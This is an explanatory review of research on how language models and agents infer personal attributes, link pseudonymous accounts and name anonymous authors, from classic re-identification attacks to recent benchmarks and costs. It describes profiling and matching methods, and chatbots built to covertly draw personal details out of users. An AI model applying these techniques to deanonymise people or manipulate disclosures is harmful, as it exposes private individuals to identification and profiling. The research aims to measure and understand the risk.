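# How language models link scattered personal data: the evidence on inference, re-identification and profiling

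## What it means to link personal data, and why it used to be hard

Linking personal data means concluding that two or more pieces of data concern the same person. Suppose a woman writes on a forum, under a nickname, that she works as a vet. Months later she complains that the bridge into her town has closed again, and in another thread she asks for advice about twins who start school in September. Each detail fits many people, but a small town may have only four vets, and perhaps only one of them has twins of that age. A neighbour who reads all three posts could then work out who she is.

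People have always linked personal data about each other, slowly and one case at a time. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this with text that nobody prepared for the purpose. So can agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps without human direction. Studies that measure how well they do it take most of their ideas from research that predates the models.

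### Inferring, linking and naming

An *attribute inference* derives a fact that a person did not state, as when a reader works out from the bridge which town the vet lives in. The reader still doesn't know who she is. *Linking* connects records that belong to the same person, as when a reader decides that the forum nickname and a username on a recipe site belong to the same woman. Both accounts may be pseudonymous, meaning that each has a lasting username not openly tied to a real name, so linking can produce a detailed profile of someone whose name is still unknown. *Re-identification*, which many papers call deanonymisation, attaches the real name.

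A program can be good at guessing which city a person lives in and still be unable to name them, because too many people live in a city. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, argue that naming someone takes more than predicting an attribute, because an agent has to gather clues, narrow down the candidates and support a hypothesis about one individual. But attribute inference is often the first step towards naming someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe deanonymisation as profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity.

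### How ordinary details single someone out

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, singles out a person by itself. A *quasi-identifier*, such as a profession or a birth date, applies to many people but can single someone out when combined with other details.

If an anonymous writer lives in a city of 400,000 people and 1 person in 2,000 there has the writer's profession, 200 candidates remain. If 1 in 40 graduated in the same year as the writer, 5 remain. Another detail that fits only one of the five, such as having a child at a particular school, leaves one person. None of these details comes close to identifying anyone on its own, since the graduation year alone would have left 10,000 people.

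Researchers often do the same calculation in *bits*. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so adding bits is equivalent to multiplying fractions. Singling out one person among 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits. The profession provides 11 of them, the graduation year 5.3 and the last cue the remaining 2.3.

Both versions assume that the cues are independent, so that 1 in 40 members of the profession graduated in that year, just as 1 in 40 people in the city did. But real cues overlap. If someone has already said she is a vet, mentioning her degree in veterinary medicine reveals nothing new, and the pool stays at 200 candidates. Multiplying the fractions as if the cues were independent then makes the pool look much smaller than it is.

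Dependence between characteristics can also make a combination rarer than the separate frequencies suggest. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Neither the postcode nor a birth date in 1954 looks unusual, but in the 1990 census fewer than 12 people under 65 lived there, so the two together nearly identify the person. The paper also includes a table of twelve hospital records. Six of the patients are white and five are women, so one would expect two or three white women, but there is only one. Sweeney concluded that the frequencies of single characteristics do not in general predict the frequencies of combinations, so the combinations have to be counted in the whole population.

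Calculating how far each detail narrows the pool of possible people explains how identification can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. Research in the field has largely consisted of counting how often it happens.

### Four results from before language models

Sweeney bought the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital records that US states were passing on to researchers and companies often also included postcode, birth date and sex, along with a diagnosis but no name. The voter list served as *auxiliary information*, the outside data that someone compares with an anonymous record. Five postcodes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates made 365,000 combinations possible for only 54,805 voters, so most voters could expect to be the only one with their combination.

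She then made the same estimate for the whole country from 1990 census summaries. The combination of postcode, sex and full date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With town in place of postcode the figure was 53%, and with county it was 18%. The 87% figure has become the most famous in the field, but it is probably too high for later data. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%. Counting bits of information alone would suggest a higher share than either estimate. Cook, in the blog post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, calculates that the three details together carry 29.7 bits, while singling out one US resident takes between 28 and 29. The actual share is lower because people cluster in some postcodes and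 age groups, and because even in an evenly spread population some people would share all three details by chance.

Around 31 July 2006, the internet company AOL put users' search queries online for researchers. *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, lists 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts, covering March to May of that year. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but the number kept all of an account's queries together, so three months of searches could be read much like a diary. AOL withdrew the files about a week later, but copies were already circulating. On 9 August the *New York Times* published the name and photograph of one user, whom its reporters had found by studying the queries. A *Washington Post* story that month said that another group's complaint had identified 10 to 15 people.

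In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released about 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an outsider would have to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Their program compared a handful of known ratings with every record and scored how closely they matched. Rarely rated films counted for more, because each film's weight was 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who had rated it. The program accepted the best-scoring record only if its score exceeded the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reported no match.

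Eight film ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, were enough to pick out 99% of records if the dates were right to within two weeks. Two ratings with dates right to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, only about 3 of the 19 bits of information needed at the start were still missing, leaving roughly eight candidates. Narayanan and Shmatikov warned against adding up the information from each film, because the audiences of films overlap.

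These percentages come from a simulation in which the "known" ratings were sampled from the Netflix records. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested the method on real outside data, but used only a few dozen users of the film website IMDb because its terms of service restricted automated collection. They matched two of these users to Netflix records. The two matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate, while for nearly everyone else the gap was 2 or less. This is very strong statistical evidence, but nobody could confirm the matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov called the test a proof of concept. Ko and colleagues have since rerun both the Netflix and the AOL attacks with agents.

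An attacker who makes such a match learns the rest of the record. Someone who had rated a few films publicly under their own name, and hundreds more privately, would have all their private ratings exposed. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed that the match also reduces the person's future privacy, because a new alias that mentions films from the same record can be traced to the same name.

Location data proved even more revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points, each a place and a time, could single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset of 1.5 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that four points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of a million and, according to a statistical model, would single out about 93% of 60 million. The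 paper was responding to the objection that such high figures only occur in small datasets, including one critic's estimate that four points would single out just 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. The lower bounds that Farzanehfar and colleagues could prove mathematically are weaker, at 22% for four points and 87% for five. They also found that simpler models, which ignore how people actually move, overestimate how many people can be singled out.

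To link a unique location trace to a name, someone must already know where the target was on four occasions. Each of the other attacks had a similar requirement.

| Attack | Structured data | Expertise | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records and voter list (Sweeney) | Two tables with the same three columns | Recognising which columns identify people in combination | Little, once both tables are in hand |
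| AOL search logs | Almost none; the clues were in free text | A reporter's skill at following up leads | Reading queries and checking leads, one user at a time |
| Netflix ratings (Narayanan and Shmatikov) | Film, rating and date for both the record and the target | Designing and tuning a matching program | Collecting some ratings for each target |
| Phone locations (de Montjoye) | Time-stamped positions for everyone in the dataset | Statistical analysis of movement traces | Learning four places and times for each target |

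A computer could match data stored in columns, but only after someone had found two overlapping sources and worked out how to compare them. A person had to read free text.

### Practical obscurity

Most of what people write online is free text. Lermen and colleagues note that these attacks left pseudonymous accounts on forums and review sites largely untouched because the posts had no columns to match and skilled investigators saved their time for valuable targets. This kind of protection is called *practical obscurity*. Information has it when it is public but scattered, so that collecting it takes effort.

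Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, traces the term "practical obscurity" to a 1989 US Supreme Court opinion, which contrasted records spread over courthouses and police stations with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for the term lists barriers such as travel to see the record, the passage of time and the limits of indexing. Putting public records on the internet lowered all these barriers, but someone still had to notice that a remark in one place and a line in another were about the same person.

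A language model can do much of that remaining work. It can read years of posts and summarize the facts they state or imply, which supplies something close to the columns that Narayanan and Shmatikov had from the start. Software can then search for people who resemble the summary, either in a large collection of profiles or, if the model has web access, on the open internet. Finally, the model can compare the most promising candidates with the original text and discard those that contradict it. The Netflix program lacked this last check and could only choose the highest-scoring record or none.

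Lermen and colleagues stress that their models relied on the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the change is in the cost. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 for each profile it tried to name. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That conclusion also depends on error rates, because a cheap program that names the wrong person most of the time is nearly useless, though it can still harm the people it names.

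### How researchers score the guesses

To score a program's guess, researchers need the *ground truth*, the correct answer, which the program isn't given. They also need to know the *candidate pool*, the set of people or accounts the program searches for a match, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with 10,000.

Suppose a program is tested on 100 pseudonymous accounts. The owners of 80 are in the candidate pool. The owners of the other 20 are not, so the program should *abstain*, or decline to guess, on those accounts. It names an owner for 50 accounts and abstains on the rest, and 45 of the names are correct. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that are correct, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its *recall*, the share of owners in the pool that it correctly identified, is 45 out of 80, or 56%.

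Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If the researchers make the program answer every time, it might get 60 names right out of 100, which raises recall to 75% and lowers precision to 60%. If they let it answer only when its confidence is high, it might offer 20 names and get 19 right, for 95% precision and 24% recall. A recall figure therefore means little without the matching precision. An attacker who wants to act on the result without checking it may well find the cautious setting more useful.

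Precision also depends on how many of the targets are in the pool being searched. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 targets are in the pool, and a program finds half of those 10 but matches 5% of the other 990 to the wrong person. It produces 5 correct matches and about 50 wrong ones, a precision of roughly 9%. Lermen and colleagues assume in most of their experiments that every target has a match in the pool, which they call the best case for the attacker. An attacker searching for strangers on the open internet can't rely on that assumption.

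### Memorised data and users' own disclosures

Linking is easy to confuse with memorisation, another privacy problem with language models. A model can memorise parts of its training data, such as a phone number from a web page, and repeat them. Researchers have long studied how to extract such passages. A memorised fact already existed in one place, whereas an agent that links data may reach a conclusion that no single source contained. Deleting the phone number from the training data would not prevent such a conclusion.

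People also disclose personal data to chatbots themselves, as when somebody types in a diagnosis. The worry is that the information will spread further. For example, it might resurface in a later conversation, or an agent might pass it to a third party while booking an appointment. Ko and colleagues describe a body of tests for this, which examine what information agents access, use and reveal. Those tests do not measure whether an agent can identify people from a text after somebody has removed their names.

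In practice the categories overlap. Chat transcripts can become the anonymous text that another model tries to attribute, and both Ko and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues ran experiments on redacted interviews about people's use of AI. What looks like inference can also be recall. A model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it retained from training and can use without looking anything up, may include a well-known person's life story, and the model can then recognise that person from a few hints without inferring anything.

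## Inferring personal attributes from a person's own words and pictures

Before language models, a program that guessed an author's age or sex needed training on many labelled texts, and it could guess only the few attributes the labels covered. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general-purpose models could infer many attributes without such training. Most later studies have borrowed its attribute list, scoring or labelling method.

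### A test on 520 Reddit profiles

The team drew 520 random public profiles from Reddit, where people post under usernames in topical forums called subreddits. They kept only the 5,814 comments posted in 381 subreddits where people were likely to mention personal details, such as those for particular cities.

Two of the researchers then read every profile and noted what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, current location and place of birth. They could see which subreddit each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. They also rated each inference from 1 to 5 for certainty and difficulty.

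The paper illustrates the hardness ratings with invented comments modelled on real ones. A comment about watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six rates a 2, because finding the writer's age takes only arithmetic. If the writer mentions first grade instead of their age, the comment rates a 3. A Swiss student's remark about having to do "RS" before university rates a 4, because to infer that the student is male, a reader may have to look up that RS is army recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. At level 5, the reader must infer Athens from someone's description of being pushed around ancient ruins as a baby and their remark that half of the ruins are now in the British Museum.

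The models received the comments without the subreddit names and gave three guesses for each attribute. Staab and colleagues scored these against the 1,066 labels that the readers were at least "quite certain" of, and counted an age as correct if it was within five years. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time (*top-1 accuracy*) and within its three guesses 95.2% of the time (*top-3*). It did best on sex, at 98%, and worst on income, at 63%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

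People took about 112 hours to label the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The time difference is partly because GPT-4 handled eight requests at once. On a single profile, it took 5 to 20 seconds, while a person took a few minutes.

The models might have seen these comments in training. To check, the researchers gave several models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared their continuations with the real endings. Nearly all the close matches were text common across the internet, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. So those models had not memorised the comments word for word, though the test can't rule out vaguer recall.

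### From cue to conclusion

In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about a nasty intersection on their commute where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. In a hook turn, a driver keeps to the left of the junction and waits there for the lights to change before turning right. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, because hook turns are particularly common there.

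The inference depends on both the hook turn and the commute. A tourist might also complain about hook turns but would have no commute, and commuting alone fits nearly every working adult in the world. Deleting place names would not have protected the writer, because the comment contained none.

Often no single cue is that strong. *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a 2026 paper, analyses a text whose writer complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, finds the mall crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and pays 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening ceremony of the Asian Games. The vocabulary suggests the Gulf, and the Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. The paper puts the writer's age at 28 to 33, which assumes the writer was between 12 and 17 in 2010. But the text mentions only school,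 and a writer who was seven at the time would now be about 23.

### Chatbots that draw out the clues

A chatbot can also ask users questions that draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues judged that testing this on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they used GPT-4 to simulate both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot posed as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. The 20 simulated users had instructions not to reveal any of this.

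Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. Its 60.3% accuracy for location is striking given how many possible places there are, while its 67.9% for sex is much less so because random guessing would get 50%. A model told to keep a secret may reveal it more or less readily than a person would.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 real participants. Chatbots designed to extract personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy, and participants saw little risk in them. The trial measured what people disclosed, whereas the simulation measured what a model could infer from users trying not to disclose anything.

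### Who decides what the right answer is

Human readers labelled the Reddit users' attributes in the 2023 study, and none of the users confirmed the labels. GPT-4's 85.5% is therefore its rate of agreement with those readers, and if a comment misled the reader and the model in the same way, the model's answer was counted as correct. Staab and colleagues had about a quarter of the data labelled a second time. The two readers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and only 7 of the disagreements were serious. On the 222, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.7%. The readers' agreement shows that the labels were consistent, but both readers could still have made the same mistaken assumption.

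SynthPAI, a dataset of comments by invented people, has become the standard test of personal attribute inference. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because nobody could responsibly publish real people's profiles. GPT-4 wrote 300 personal profiles, and language models playing those people exchanged 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads. Forty participants asked to tell these comments from real Reddit ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

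The researchers could check the human labels against each character's profile, and 83% of them matched. If readers were equally accurate on real people, about one in six of the Reddit labels would be wrong. The actual error rate could well be lower, because a model writing as a character may have failed to write like the person in the profile.

Yukhymenko and colleagues then discarded the labels that didn't match, which left 1,110. So SynthPAI contains only attributes that a human reader had worked out correctly, and a score on it measures how often a model finds what a careful reader can find, not how many people reveal their age or income. The Reddit study has the same limit. Its 520 profiles and eight attributes make 4,160 possible labels, and the readers were confident about only a quarter of them.

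Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models, and GPT-4 again did best, scoring 76%. Scores were generally about ten points lower than on the real comments, but the models ranked in the same order. The researchers attributed much of the difference to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the simulated people were instructed not to do.

Other studies check the model's guesses against what people report about themselves. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the Reddit histories of 208 people who displayed their age and sex in a tag beside their username. The researchers removed comments that directly revealed either attribute, leaving 93,591 comments. OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading each history in a single pass, got 92.1% of the labels right, even counting the seven users whose histories were too long for it. The scoring was lenient, because a guessed age range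 counted as correct if it contained the real age, and the test covered only two attributes. Even so, it is good evidence that models' high scores on Reddit data don't merely come from making the same guesses as human readers.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) checks a model's guesses about people against their survey answers. The model sees a growing portion of each person's ChatGPT history, from the first 5% to all of it, with identifying details removed. The researchers record the smallest portion at which the guess is right and stays right. For 212 users in India, they did the same with Google and YouTube records and added religion, income and voting preference to the attributes guessed. Using survey answers deals with the problem of labels, but the measure is easy to misread. A model that guessed the same age bracket for everyone would appear to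 need only 5% of the history of each person in that bracket.

### Open-ended profiles

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents that records whatever attributes it can find, as a real profiler would, instead of working from a list of eight. Using GPT-4, it produced an average of 86 attributes per user for 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. In one example, it used a man's doubts about fitting into a small sports car as a clue to his height.

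More than half of the attributes were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles. Fewer than 5% of users had given a direct identifier. Du and colleagues also found that users who revealed the most sensitive information tended to reveal fewer identifying details, which suggests that many people take some care.

Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted all those inferred with high confidence, which made up 98% of the sample. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for these users, so the check can only show that the conclusions were reasonable given the posts. Their Twitter data, however, included academics and PhD students, whose profiles they could compare with public homepages. Even after software had masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, 88% of the attributes GPT-4 inferred for academics and 90% of those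 it inferred for students were correct. A profile cost about $0.59 and took 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

Du and colleagues tested whether such profiles could lead to a name by comparing the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles to members of the professional network LinkedIn. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, only one candidate matched on location, occupation, education and gender, and that person's age and language also fitted. These ten were the easiest cases, so the result is weak evidence about the other 240.

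Two studies disagree about whether AutoProfiler's four agents improve on a single pass by the same model. On SynthPAI, Du and colleagues found that AutoProfiler was more accurate on every attribute. With GPT-4, accuracy on occupation rose from 74% to 95%. Khan and colleagues, whose own system competes with both methods, reran the comparison with GPT-4o and found no advantage, with 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the single pass. On the long histories from real users, AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 users. Among the 143 users whom every method could handle, it scored 82.2% and the single pass 94.8%. The two teams used different models and scored the answers differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But if Khan and colleagues are right, anyone with access to a good model can already do most of what AutoProfiler does without building a special system.

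### Common answers and stereotypes

A guess can be right just because most people in the sample share the answer. If 90% of a group are employed, a program that always answers "employed" scores 90% without using anything they wrote. Accuracy is only meaningful when compared with this *majority baseline*.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models with web access, GPT-4o and o3, could infer the age, gender, social class and politics of people with accounts on X (formerly Twitter), given only their usernames. The owners of the 1,384 accounts had reported these attributes in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on every attribute, and o3 was right more than half the time on every attribute except politics.

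Alizadeh and colleagues compare the models' accuracy with random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time for their four age groups. But one of those groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so guessing "25 to 64" every time would be right for most people. The researchers also merged three of the five social classes into "middle" and three of the five political positions into "moderate", so always guessing those answers would probably score well too. Accuracy above 50% is therefore weak evidence that the models learned much from the accounts.

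Other results are harder to explain by guessing the most common answer. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tweets from a 2018 competition in which half the authors were men and half women, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 authors. The best competitor, a program trained for the task, had scored 82.2% on a different sample from the same competition. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 reached 86% on location, which is also hard to get right by repeating a common answer because there are so many cities.

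Khan and colleagues provide another kind of control. Their system cites the posts on which it bases each inference, typically about 3% of a person's history. A model given only those posts recovered 51.9% of the age and sex labels, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts by the same person. Always guessing the more common sex would have recovered at least a quarter of all the labels, so the model must mostly have given no answer when the posts contained no clue. Removing the cited posts from the full history also lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones.

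A model can also beat the baseline by stereotyping. In an experiment with US census records, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about each person, such as their area, job and citizenship, and asked it to guess another, such as income. It clearly beat the majority baseline, and on several attributes it came close to a program trained on about 100,000 such records. They took this as a sign that the model has the statistical knowledge needed for inference. But the same knowledge leads it to treat each person as a typical member of their group, so it will be wrong about those who aren't. A writer's mention of a hook turn, by contrast, is evidence about that writer's own daily life.

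Alizadeh and colleagues saw signs of such stereotyping in a test using 48 fake X accounts, 21 of which the platform suspended. The suspended accounts showed only a name and a profile picture, yet the models guessed gender and politics about as well as they did for the working accounts. A first name is usually a fair guide to gender, but a name and a picture are a poor basis for guessing someone's politics. GPT-4o had generated the pictures to fit each account's assigned demographics, so guesses based on stereotypes could be right for these accounts but wrong for real people. The sample was also too small for firm conclusions.

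SynthPAI may have the same weakness. A model writing as a retired nurse on a low income will draw on its associations with such people, and a second model with similar associations can then guess the profile. Human labellers checked the answers, but they may well know the same stereotypes.

Models can also make more errors about some groups than others. In the survey sample, GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates, and o3 recognised men's gender more reliably than women's. On the fake accounts, a small web-browsing version of Llama 3 did not label any account as female. Alizadeh and colleagues found fewer differences between groups in the survey sample than among the fake accounts, and suggest that the models may be biased mainly against accounts with little activity.

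### Photographs

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) repeated the Reddit study with photographs. They chose pictures that mostly show rooms and belongings, and fewer than 10% of their 554 labels came from images in which any part of a person was visible. In one example, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process images, inferred from a Green Bay Packers logo in a student's room that the student probably lived in Wisconsin. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since the football team has fans elsewhere.

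GPT-4V got 77.6% of the labels right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 81%. The best freely downloadable model reached 66.4%. Processing the whole set cost $12 and took five minutes, while the human labellers needed about 40 hours.

GPT-4V's accuracy on locations depends heavily on how exact the answer has to be. It named at least the right country for 87% of the homes, but matched the label's level of detail, such as a city or state, for only 58%. For the place where a photograph was taken, the figures were 79% and 35%. When the model could enlarge parts of the picture, accuracy at the label's level of detail rose to about 65% for homes and 39% for where photographs were taken.

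| Attribute | Reddit comments, GPT-4 (Staab and colleagues) | SynthPAI, GPT-4 (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | SynthPAI, GPT-5 in a single pass (Du and colleagues) | Photographs, GPT-4V (Tömekçe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| Current location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 87.0% (right country is enough) |
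| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 46.3% |

The 94.5% for sex deserves some suspicion because hardly anyone appears in the pictures. Google's Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3%, mainly because its responses often stated that a photograph without a person gave no basis for an answer. A model's answer may match a human reader's label because both reflect the same stereotype, such as what a woman's bedroom looks like. Tömekçe and colleagues compared each label with the poster's last 100 comments, but they dropped only the labels that the comments contradicted, so some of the remaining labels were unconfirmed.

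Several pictures from one person can reveal more than a single one. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a test with thousands of annotated photographs in which models have to profile someone from a whole collection. The attributes include health conditions and psychological traits, which are even harder to establish correctly than income or age because an annotator can hardly diagnose someone from the pictures they took.

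### Newer models

More recent models show steady but modest gains. Du and colleagues ran the single-pass method on SynthPAI with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Averaged over the eight attributes, it was about 80% accurate, compared with 78% for GPT-4. With AutoProfiler, GPT-5 averaged about 90%. These figures are hard to compare across papers, because a change in scoring can evidently affect accuracy more than a new generation of models does. Khan and colleagues reported 88.7% for a single pass by the older GPT-4o, but they used a selection of labels from the same dataset and scored more leniently.

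*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2026) tested eleven models on finding every person mentioned in a text and inferring up to 15 kinds of personal information about each. The texts were judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and invented online posts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did best, finding 96% of the people and getting 91% of the information right. Some of that information, such as names and email addresses, can appear outright in the text, which makes it easier to find than an income the model has to guess.

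When two human annotators labelled the same texts, they agreed on 91% of the judgments and 94% of the posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already close to that level, and stronger models have appeared since. Tests with human labels can't measure much further improvement here, because beyond that level a model's apparent mistakes will increasingly include cases where the label is wrong.

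## Naming the author of a single text without any search

A model that has inferred a writer's city, job and age still has to find a person who matches. It may be able to skip that step if the writer has published a great deal, because training exposes models to signed articles, papers and forum posts by very many people. The knowledge a model retains from training, called parametric knowledge, can link a name to a writing style and a set of interests. The model can then identify who wrote an unsigned text directly from the text.

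The main evidence that models can name a text's author without searching comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, whereas Lermen and colleagues' methods relied on web search or a pool of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model tested, named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews.

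### What stylometry needs

*Stylometry*, the attribution of texts by statistics of word use, is much older than language models. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of common words such as "upon" to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed Federalist Papers. Common words are useful because people use them whatever the topic, and few writers notice how often they use each one.

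A standard measure is Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. It takes the most frequent words, often 100 or more, and expresses each writer's rate for each word as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The distance between two writers is the average gap between their z-scores:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Suppose writers use "of" 30 times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An anonymous text with 40 uses per 1,000 has a z-score of 2. If one candidate's usual score is 1.8 and another's is −0.5, the gaps are 0.2 and 2.5, so the text is closer to the first candidate on this word. Repeating this for every word on the list gives each candidate an average gap, and the candidate with the smallest is the best match.

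The method can name only people on its list of candidates, and it needs a fair amount of writing by each of them. A language model also needs writing samples, but it got them during training, and its candidates are all the people whose names it can produce.

### The texts and the scores

If a signed copy of a text was in the training data, a model could name the author by reproducing what it had memorized. Desai and colleagues therefore collected 18,677 texts, all of which either had never been public with their authors' names or were too recent for the models to have seen.

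By far the largest set contains 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the study's authors, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, had ethics approval to analyse the reviews. He ran these tests alone and sent no reviewer's name to the companies behind the models. A second private set contains 398 reviews that six people wrote for 26 conferences and workshops. Four of them co-wrote the study, and the other two were doctoral students.

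The other four sets are public: signed reviews from 47 journals, new papers on computational linguistics, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All went online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June. The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names and usernames, but left in citations of the writer's own work.

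| Texts (number) | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews by six volunteers (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers, any co-author (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
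| Reddit comments, username (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

A random guess among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time. The scoring for that set accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.1%, still far above chance.

Apparent AI writing partly explains the low score on journal reviews. Detection software flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. On reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, which include many by prominent experts, it named the reviewer 78% of the time.

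The figure for the volunteers' reviews is almost the same as for the ICML set, but it provides little additional evidence because six people from one circle of researchers can't represent reviewers in general. Results varied a lot between writers. Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior volunteers from 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four from 23%. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter and came from two of the volunteers.

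### Exposure and familiarity

On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with activity. Fable 5.2 found the username behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same subreddit over a year (based on 165 comments). The figure was 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts there and 2% for people with none. Fiction shows the same pattern when popularity on the book site Goodreads is used as a proxy for exposure. Fable 5.2 named the writer of every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings, of half the stories by authors with 1,000 to 10,000, and of 4% of the stories by authors with no Goodreads profile.

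Activity and popularity are only proxies for what is in a model's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Desai and colleagues found a better proxy by giving the model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

The familiarity rating also predicted identification better than the outside measures did. In pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 identified one and not the other, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting count about 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers, a researcher's paper and citation counts hardly correlated with Fable 5.2's success (0.13 and 0.11). The correlation was somewhat stronger (0.31) for the number of times the researcher's name appeared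 near the name of a machine learning conference in an open collection of training text.

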